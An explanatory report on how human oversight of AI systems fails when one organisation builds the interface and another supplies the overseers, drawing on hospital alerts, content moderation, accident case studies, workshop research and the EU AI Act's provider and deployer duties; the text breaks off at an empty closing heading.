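# Human oversight of AI when one organisation builds the interface and another supplies the people

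## What does it mean to split oversight between two organisations?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals rely on it when software predicts which patients will deteriorate, employers when software ranks job applicants, and social media companies when software flags posts. Often one organisation employs the people who oversee the system and another designs the interface they use. For example, a hospital buys warning software from a vendor, and its own nurses respond to the warnings.

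The builder is the organisation that designs the screens, alerts, explanations and controls. The staffing organisation is the one that selects, trains, schedules and manages the people who oversee the AI.

### The basic terms

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. They also describe oversight as "distributed", meaning that it may be shared across several people, layers of management or organisations.

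An overseer is a person who watches or reviews an AI system's outputs and can intervene. The oversight interface is everything the overseer uses to see those outputs and act on them, including the sound an alert makes and the box where a nurse types her reason for dismissing it. An override is an overseer's decision to reject, change or reverse an output.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced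 it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles for people who work with AI systems by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a necessary step in the process, which Baum and Laux call a "gate". If the system carries on regardless, the person is a "switch", someone who supervises from outside and may intervene. They point to a scale of automation that engineers have used since 2000. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next level up, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. An absent overseer therefore blocks the action at the first level and permits it at the second.

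A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine. Baum and Laux would not call a person who clicks "approve" on everything an overseer. They reserve the word for a switch who has been prepared for the job and can actually reduce risk. The EDPS uses the term more loosely, and its examples include content moderators who review each flagged post. The looser usage is more common and more convenient here, as long as it is clear whether a given overseer is a gate or a switch. One person can also be both, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem because someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

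### One alert, from start to finish

Most American hospitals now use predictive software, and the most common supplier is the company that provides their electronic patient records. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating over the next few hours, and at three in the morning it raises an alert about a man recovering from surgery.

1. The system produces an output. The software combines the man's heart rate, blood pressure and latest blood tests into a score, and the score crosses the threshold for an alert. The builder controls the model. The hospital controls much of what goes into it, since a reading that nobody has entered cannot change the score. Control of the threshold depends on what the builder leaves adjustable.

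2. The interface displays the output. The builder decides whether the nurse sees a number, a colour or a sentence, and whether any reasons appear beside it. The hospital may still choose which staff receive the alert and on which device.

3. The nurse notices it, or doesn't. Here control is mixed. The builder chose the sound and the position on the screen, while the hospital chose how many patients she looks after and how many other products sound alarms on the same ward. Gaube and colleagues list poor interface design among the things that impede detection, alongside gaps in attention, motivation and training.

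4. She judges it. Does the score fit the man in the bed? The builder can help with an explanation, an estimate of the software's confidence, and the instructions for use, the document that tells the buyer what the system can do, where it fails and how people should oversee it. The hospital contributes her training and her knowledge of the patient. She may know that his blood pressure always drops after this operation.

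5. She needs the authority and the time to act. Both come almost entirely from the hospital. Its policy settles whether she may dismiss the alert or summon the emergency team on her own, and its rota settles whether she has ten minutes to spare. Formal authority can be worth little. In Poland, as the EDPS recounts, employment advisers had the power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

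6. She acts. The builder determines whether a dismissal takes one click or a form with six fields. Whether a doctor can come when she calls is up to the hospital. Gaube and colleagues call this the feasibility of an intervention: the action has to be available, it has to address the risk at hand, and its cost in effort and delay matters.

7. Someone or something records the result. The builder designs the software's log and the hospital keeps the patient's notes. If the two never meet, the builder may know that the nurse dismissed the alert without knowing whether the man then became ill. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues the loop does close. A radiologist corrects a report, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

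At most steps in this chain, each organisation supplies something the other cannot easily replace. The exceptions are authority and time, nearly all of which come from one organisation. The EDPS, following earlier research, lists four conditions for effective oversight, which are split between the organisations in a similar way. The overseer needs a means of intervening and the relevant information, both of which come mostly through the builder's interface. She also needs agency, meaning the real ability to override when an override is right, and what the researchers call "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk. Her employer can strengthen these last two or undermine them, for instance by setting targets that reward speed. A weakness in what either organisation supplies can undo the other's careful work.

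The nurse's position depends on which process she is overseeing. The software raises alerts whether or not she touches it, so for the alerts she is a switch, which is how Baum and Laux classify a clinician who supervises an intensive-care warning system. For the treatment she is closer to a gate, because an alert alone does not treat the patient. If a patient is deteriorating and the score stays low, there is no alert for her to reject, and she has to spot the danger without help from the interface. Baum and Laux count this as part of the clinician's corrective role too, since she may need to intervene where the system has not.

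The builder remains involved after the sale. Baum and Laux describe a cycle in which the hospital repeatedly sets up the tool, uses it and inspects the results. This cycle takes place within a longer period, from first deployment to retirement, in which the provider remains responsible for updating and managing the product. An update may therefore change the tool after a nurse has spent a year learning how it behaves.

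### Three arrangements

The hospital alert shows the simplest arrangement, in which a vendor sells a tool and the customer staffs it. The same arrangement applies when employers buy software to rank job applicants, with recruiters in place of nurses. The customer pays the builder, chooses among products if there are several, and manages its own employees. Much of what it knows about the tool comes from the instructions for use and whatever else the vendor chooses to disclose.

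In content moderation, a platform builds the tool that flags posts and pays a contractor to supply the people who review them, so the builder is the staffing organisation's client. In the EDPS's description of the work, an automated system marks an image or video as potentially harmful, and a moderator employed by a subcontractor has seconds to assess it. A hospital unhappy with an interface can complain as a customer or buy another one, whereas a contractor with the same complaint is criticising the company that pays it.

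In a third arrangement, a laboratory builds an AI agent and employees of the laboratory's customers supervise it. An agent takes a high-level goal from a user, turns it into a plan and carries out the plan by running code, editing files or using websites. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) list approval checkpoints, pause buttons, undo options and warnings as the usual tools for supervision. Passi and Singh divide the work much as the hospital example does. Builders shape the technical conditions for inspecting and steering an agent's work, while the organisations that adopt the agent shape whether users have the time, authority and resources to act on what they find.

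With agents, even the overseer's position can depend on a setting. Builders often let users choose how much an agent may do alone, for example by requiring permission before it deletes a file. An employee who must approve each deletion acts as a gate. If the setting is changed so that the agent no longer needs permission, the same employee becomes a switch, who watches a list of completed actions and can pause the agent.

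The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has terms for two sides of this kind, "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions are in *Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online. The terms fit a hospital and its software vendor well, and they usually fit an agent laboratory and its business customers.

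The roles of provider and deployer do not fit content moderation. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a platform that builds a moderation tool for itself is both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, which need not involve technical control. A company can hold both roles at once, and it remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. The Commission took the same position in its earlier *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

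The examples in the 2026 guidelines include media outlets and advertisers, but the reasoning also applies here. The platform holds both titles, and the firm that hires, trains and schedules the moderators will normally hold neither, so the Act's duties for both roles fall on the platform. The result could differ for a contractor that brought its own AI tool and decided how to use it. The Commission notes that a company that orders an advertisement from an agency, with no control over whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. Both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The terms "builder" and "staffing organisation" avoid this difficulty because they describe who does which work, whatever the legal title.

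### Why divide the work at all

To keep everything in-house, a hospital would have to employ people who can train models and design interfaces, and a vendor would have to run wards. Few organisations are good at both. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction within oversight, where developers can check a system's technical functioning against benchmarks, whereas specialists in the field judge its outputs using professional knowledge and familiarity with the setting. The researchers suggest that good oversight may often require distributing it.

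Scale is another reason, because a vendor with many customers can recognise a pattern that no single hospital could, provided that the hospitals report what they see. If a fault spoils one alert in 10,000, a hospital that receives 20 alerts a day will see it about once in 500 days, and the nurse who notices it will probably think it a fluke. A vendor with 200 such customers handles 4,000 alerts a day, so the fault turns up every two or three days.

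Cost also encourages the split. An interface is expensive to design but cheap to reuse, so it makes sense for many customers to share one. Hiring a moderation contractor lets a platform add or cut reviewers without recruiting them itself. But some of the savings may come from worse working conditions for reviewers. The EDPS reports that subcontracted moderators often view graphic violence and child abuse material without mental health support. It regards stable and decent conditions as a basis for effective oversight, so a cheap contract can provide less effective oversight than it appears to.

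The division can also provide some independence. Baum and Laux recommend adding an overseer elsewhere in the structure who can keep a critical distance when the person closest to the system both runs and checks it. That overseer could come from a separate organisation. A hospital has no particular reason to overpraise its vendor's model, and its clinicians can say so if they think the alerts are useless. A moderation contractor whose income depends on the platform is much less free to criticise it.

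## How can oversight fail when both organisations do their part?

Errors can get through even when the builder tests its interface thoroughly and the staffing organisation trains its people well. Each organisation normally checks its own work against its own standard. For example, a vendor's product may pass a trial and a hospital's nurses may pass a course, but neither check covers how those nurses use the product on a full ward.

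### How 81% becomes 50%

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. For an overseer to stop an error, the interface has to reveal it, and she has to notice it and be able to act. In the builder's trial, the interface reveals 90% of the errors, and the testers notice 90% of those and can act on all the errors they notice. Then the product goes to a customer, whose staff notice 70% of the errors the interface reveals and can act on 80% of those they notice.

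| | Builder's trial | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Interface reveals the error | 90% | 90% |
| Overseer notices it | 90% | 70% |
| Overseer can act | 100% | 80% |
| Share of errors stopped | 81% | about 50% |
| Errors stopped, out of 50 | about 40 | about 25 |

The interface is the same in both columns, but about 25 errors get through in the field, compared with about 10 in the trial. This can happen without anyone being careless. Testers know they are looking for errors, have nothing else to do, and can reject whatever they like without annoying a manager.

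Neither organisation can see how many errors staff miss. Suppose the builder's log shows that staff rejected 25 of the 1,000 outputs, all of them rightly. The system may have made 25 errors and staff caught them all, or it may have made 250 and they caught a tenth. The log would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to know how many outputs were wrong, and nobody recorded the errors that went unnoticed. The staffing organisation can count completed courses and filled shifts, and its staff can report errors they spotted but could do nothing about, but they can't report errors they overlooked.

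*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of accidents involving automated systems, describes a similar gap in aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Whether the pilot can take over in that time depends on how the pilot and the autopilot interact, which no certificate covers.

The drop also limits what either organisation can achieve alone. If the builder's interface revealed every error, the share of errors stopped in the field would rise only from 50% to 56%. If instead the staffing organisation removed every obstacle to acting, the share would rise to 63%.

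Multiplying the percentages for each step gives the correct result if each one covers only the errors that passed the previous step, so that the last is the share of noticed errors that people could act on. Two organisations that measure separately are more likely to produce overall averages, and multiplying those assumes that the steps are independent.

The success rates of these steps usually rise and fall together, because workload affects several steps at once. Suppose the interface reveals 90% of errors. Half of all errors arise on quiet shifts, when staff notice 90% of the revealed errors and can always act. The other half arise on busy shifts, when staff notice 50% and can act on 60% of those. The averages are still 70% for noticing and 80% for acting. Multiplying them by the interface's 90% gives about 50%, but staff actually stop 54% of errors. The overall figure also hides the difference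 between quiet shifts, when staff stop 81% of errors, as in the builder's trial, and busy shifts, when they stop 27%.

Multiplying averages can also give too high a figure. If staff notice more errors at night, when the ward is calm, but often have no doctor to call then, the actual figure can be 47% with the same averages. One step can also change another over time. Nurses who find that nobody comes when they call may stop looking so closely. A builder that reveals more errors by displaying many more warnings may find that staff notice fewer of them.

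### Six mechanisms

Six mechanisms could lower the field figures and keep them low, and most of them don't require anyone to break a rule.

1. The builder designs for an imagined overseer. Every interface embodies guesses about how long its users have, what they know and what they may decide. If the builder pictures a specialist with five minutes and the real overseer is a trainee with one, a full page of explanation won't help her. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, depended on doctors to catch its mistakes, but the EDPS reports that many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

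2. The staffing organisation sets workloads, thresholds or targets that defeat the design. A reviewer with 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and with 240 cases she has two. An explanation that takes three minutes to read is useful to the first reviewer and useless to the second, though nobody has touched the software. Lowering the threshold for alerts has a similar effect, because more of them arrive. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees passed notices without proper review, under targets that, the EDPS says, put volume before accuracy.

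3. Each side counts the other's safeguard. The builder tolerates some errors because a person will check the output, and the person's employer checks lightly because the builder has tested the product. In hiring, vendors claim that their software is neutral while employers rely on the vendors' assurances of compliance, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). Widder and Nafus, whose 2023 interviews with engineers *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises, describe a similar habit of taking responsibility only for the components under one's own control. Some risks don't belong to any one component. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only once a customer uses the system. The law doesn't fully close the gap,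 since the duties it gives each side don't line up neatly with the causes of automation bias.

4. Evidence of failure stays with one side. The builder may hold the record of overrides while the staffing organisation holds the complaints and knows how the cases turned out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies work, describes this in both directions. Developers of general-purpose models may lack the user data that their business customers hold, and those customers may know little about how the developers designed the model. Commercial confidentiality is a likely reason for some of the silence, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests. A recruiter who keeps a private list of CVs that the software misreads has just the data the vendor needs, and the vendor never sees it.

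5. The builder updates the system after the staff have learned its weaknesses. This can do harm even if the update is an improvement. Suppose a system makes 50 errors a month, 40 of them of a familiar kind that staff catch 80% of the time and 10 of other kinds that they catch 20% of the time. They stop 34, and 16 get through. An update cuts the total to 30, but only 5 are now of the familiar kind. Staff stop 9, and 21 get through, so a better model has led to more uncaught errors. New equipment can cause the same trouble as an update: the EDPS recounts that Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system that could push the nose down unexpectedly, and that inadequately trained pilots struggled to override it before two fatal crashes.

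6. People hold the overseer responsible for what neither organisation let her control. A medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient shouldn't take, and, in an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), the blame falls on the nurse who didn't catch it. This mechanism does its damage after the error. If the inquiry stops at the nurse, the organisations may retrain or dismiss her and leave the other five causes in place.

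### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, even if she had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people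 had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had let a problem with clogged filters run for weeks.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, is a closer parallel because one company built the aircraft and another employed the pilots. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the interface in effect discouraged the correct response. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

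Blame may fall on the operator more easily when two organisations are involved. The customer can say that the supplier's model caused the problem, and the supplier can say that the customer integrated it badly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes this as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find the point of failure. The operator who approved the output is much easier to find and, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes, is often the easiest to sue.

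The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Elish suggests that the manufacturer was blamed partly because investigators had months to work before the story became public, and partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the fault. If she is right, an overseer may be most exposed to blame when the interface shows her just enough for people to say afterwards that she should have known. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, which is enough to establish that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

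### What studies of oversight work add

Researchers have recently begun to ask overseers what the job is like. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four co-design workshops, in which potential users help to design an interface. Each workshop had three participants, all with experience of grading students' work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee a language model's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They discussed the experience, and in a second session they made paper mock-ups of a better interface.

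Most participants began by regrading everything themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They couldn't finish this way and found it frustrating. One said the format of the answers had brought back "old habits of grading exams". On reflection, participants preferred to check a subset, but they had different ideas about which. Some wanted to find points the AI had awarded unjustly, while others looked for students it had wrongly failed. These goals catch different errors, and nobody had told the participants which to pursue.

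Participants had found that direct controls drew them back into grading, so two of the groups left accept and reject buttons for individual tests out of their mock-ups. Another idea was to let people ask the AI to re-evaluate a test instead of correcting the grade themselves. The builder decides which controls to include, but that decision can change the job that the employer thinks it has assigned.

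Faas and colleagues concluded that participants needed to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues or the AI. They turned these needs into twelve considerations for designers and warned that some conflict. For example, one group wanted an on-screen penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. A friendly character might make the work more pleasant, but human-like features can also make people trust an AI too much. The workshops did not measure whether the designs helped people catch more errors, so they are better evidence of what overseers find confusing than of which designs work.

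A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight overseers in a real job for three months. They were tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before it affected students.

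In week nine the researchers added five features to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still doubted that their work mattered, because they could see only one change in response to it in three months.

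The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or show where tutors disagree, but somebody has to decide what the standard is. If the builder leaves that decision to the staffing organisation, and the staffing organisation expects the product to include it, whoever is reviewing has to decide. The study had only eight tutors, about three weeks on the new interface and no comparison group, so it could not measure how much each change helped.

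### Is the boundary really to blame?

All of this happened within a single university course, which counts against blaming the division between organisations. Large companies also have designers who never meet the people using their screens, and departments that don't share their complaints with each other. In Robodebt, the staff reviewing the notices worked for the same agency as the managers who set the targets. Gaube and colleagues mapped oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would become blurred even between its two designated overseers.

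The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is perhaps the clearest example. Uber developed the self-driving software and put its own safety driver behind the wheel. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver had been negligent, but *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* notes that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

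A boundary between organisations can also help. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of oversight, citing VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the tool is good or that officers follow it without thinking, but an outsider at least raised the question. The EDPS also discusses having two people judge a case without seeing each other's answers. In the worked example, adding a second reviewer who independently notices 70% of revealed errors would raise the share of all errors noticed from 63% to about 82%. If both reviewers use the builder's screen, however, neither will notice the 10% of errors it doesn't reveal.

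A boundary between organisations plausibly makes oversight problems harder to fix. Inside one company, a senior manager can order the designers and the overseers' managers to share their records and fix the problem. Between two companies, the same request may need a contract clause and a lawyer's approval, and each side's willingness to spend money on the fix depends on who pays when something goes wrong. This difference looks too large to ignore, but only this reasoning supports it.

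To show that dividing oversight between two organisations itself does harm, researchers would need to compare sites that use the same system and have similar staff and workloads, where some sites build and staff the oversight themselves and others divide those jobs between two organisations. They would have to measure the share of the system's errors that people stopped. Suppose both groups stop 81% in trials. If the in-house sites fall to 65% in the field and the divided sites fall to 50%, the division may well explain the extra 15-point drop. If both fall to 50%, the division probably isn't the cause.

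Even a gap of 15 points could mislead, because organisations that outsource may differ in other ways. A company that hires a contractor to save money might have overworked its own staff too. It would be better to follow sites that switch arrangements while keeping the same system and workload, and compare them with similar sites that don't switch. It would also help if some pairs of organisations shared their override records and complaints, and announced updates before they took effect. If that closed the gap, the harm would have come from missing information, which two organisations can fix without merging.

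## Which duties does the law give to each side?

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this missing information to pass between the two organisations. It also divides the work of oversight between the provider, usually the vendor that built the system, and the deployer, usually the customer whose staff oversee it.

These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I, or because its purpose falls under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, credit scoring and the sifting of CVs. A vendor can't avoid this classification by pointing to a human reviewer. The European Commission confirmed in draft guidelines of May 2026 that a human role in the process doesn't change a system's high-risk status, according to Data Protection Report's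 legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The wording of the central article on human oversight has not changed, which fits that view.

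### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Under *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system before sale, where that is technically feasible, or identify one before sale for the deployer to carry out. A built-in measure in a CV-ranking product might block each rejection until a recruiter has opened the applicant's CV. If the vendor instead tells customers that an experienced recruiter must review every rejection, the customer has to supply the recruiter.

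In both cases the provider chooses the measure. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a measure for the deployer must be "appropriate" for a deployer to implement. But the provider usually has to judge this before it knows who the customer will be. If the vendor specifies that a recruiter should spend five minutes on each rejected applicant, an employer that rejects 50 people needs about four hours of a recruiter's time, and one that rejects 5,000 needs more than 400 hours. Article 14 does not require the vendor to check whether an employer has enough recruiter time to do this.

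It is also unclear how far a provider may rely on deployers. The words "when technically feasible" could imply that a provider should build in what it can and leave only the rest to the deployer, but the text doesn't state that order of preference.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system, as supplied, must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table is an interpretation of what an overseer would still need from her employer.

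| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | What she still needs from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Time to study the system and watch it |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A workload that leaves room for doubt |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Training in the kind of case she is judging |
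| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Managers who accept overrides |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | A way to carry on working once it has stopped |

A provider can largely provide the fourth ability by adding a button, but managers may still discourage staff from using it, as some did with the Polish employment advisers.

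For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces, Article 14 bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For all other high-risk systems, the article sets neither a number of people nor a minimum time per case.

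### What the instructions for use must contain

The provider's choices reach the deployer through the instructions for use. Under *Article 13* these must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and they must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy;
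- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people, specifications for the input data, and help with explaining and interpreting outputs;
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system against the Act;
- the human oversight measures under Article 14;
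- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

Most of this list describes the system. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the vendor would have to disclose the accuracy it had measured. But the list doesn't include the 81% of errors that the vendor's testers stopped, or how much time and experience those testers had. A customer needs these details to judge whether its own staff could do as well. The list is only a minimum, so a vendor may add them. A customer could argue that instructions without them are incomplete, but no item on the list plainly requires them.

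### What the deployer must do

The deployer's first duty under Article 26 is to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. Any oversight measures the vendor writes into those instructions therefore become part of the deployer's legal duty.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and must make sure they have the "necessary" support. The Act doesn't define "necessary". A recruiter with 15 seconds to review each CV arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article doesn't mention time or staffing levels.

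Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's measures. If a vendor specifies that someone must review every rejection, the employer still decides how many reviewers to hire and which shifts they work. Because this freedom is for implementing the measures, it would be hard to read it as permission to skip them. The difficult case is an employer whose reviewers look at every rejection but have only two minutes for each.

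Recital 73 makes the division of duties less clear, although the Act's recitals explain its articles and don't create duties of their own. According to the recital, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider identifies those measures, but Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers. A software vendor that writes a training course for nurses can't guarantee that a hospital will release them from the ward to take it.

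Article 26(5) deals with information going back to the provider. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, "where relevant", inform the provider. Stricter rules apply in two situations:

- If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, without undue delay.
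- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

This should help with serious faults that a deployer has noticed, but not with errors that its staff overlooked. There is also no clear duty to share routine records of overrides, which might reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. It is unsettled whether these records count as "relevant".

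Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. The duty covers only logs under their control. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the customer may have few logs to keep and may depend on the vendor for the rest. Six months may be enough for a hospital, which often learns within days whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert, but too short for an employer, which may need a year to find out whether it hired the right person.

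### No compulsory agreement between the two

The Act does require a written agreement elsewhere in the supply chain. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let providers who rely on other companies' inputs comply fully with the Act.

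Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require a contract between the provider and the deployer, as they do between providers and their suppliers. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but these are also for contracts between providers and their suppliers. A hospital and its vendor will normally have a contract, but these articles don't require it to settle who trains the nurses, who analyses the overrides or how much notice the vendor gives before an update.

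A deployer can gain stronger rights by becoming a provider itself. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer would by setting up a general-purpose AI system to sift CVs. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including the design of oversight. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that buys a finished CV-ranking product receives the instructions for use and has to negotiate any further access for testing.

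### Why automation bias falls between them

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the article places responsibility for that bias on only one of the organisations that can reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the interface and the way it presents information, as well as to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer selects and trains the overseers and sets their workload. The bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, but the Act mentions it only in Article 14(4)(b), which is a duty for providers. Laux and Ruschemeier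 trace this mismatch to European product-safety law, which concentrates on whoever supplies the product.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty on automation bias as only a duty to give notice. A vendor could warn recruiters on screen not to trust the ranking too much, and never find out whether the warning changed anything. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective. They argue that providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely in practice.

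Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading deployers' duties under Article 26(2) together with Article 14. The "necessary" competence, training and support should then include what overseers need to stay aware of automation bias, since lawmakers thought it important enough to name. Deployers would share this duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading possible and plausible. They also think the requirement of effectiveness could oblige both sides to go beyond awareness and take proportionate, evidence-based measures to reduce the bias. For example, cutting a reviewer's workload may reduce her bias without teaching her anything about it.

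The wording of the Act is an obstacle, because lawmakers named automation bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26. Laux and Ruschemeier report that lawmakers discussed giving users and deployers a larger part in oversight, but that the final text of Article 14 doesn't reflect this. A court might treat the omission from Article 26 as deliberate. This objection is weaker against a duty to raise awareness, which fits easily under "training", than against a duty to limit workload, which would have to fit under "support". Providers can also point to the text, which requires them only to "enable" overseers to remain aware. The reply is again that oversight has to be effective.

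A measure against automation bias can also make staff too ready to reject correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Prominent warnings help staff to stop 10 more of the errors (35 instead of 25), but also lead them to reject 38 (4%) of the 950 correct outputs. Those rejections harm both the deployer and the applicants or patients affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands.

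Researchers also don't yet know enough about what causes and cures automation bias in high-risk uses of AI, and they know little about how it interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. This makes a duty to use effective remedies hard to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty would change with the evidence. Ideally, organisations would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect little support for such a costly rule. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

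### How would anyone prove a breach?

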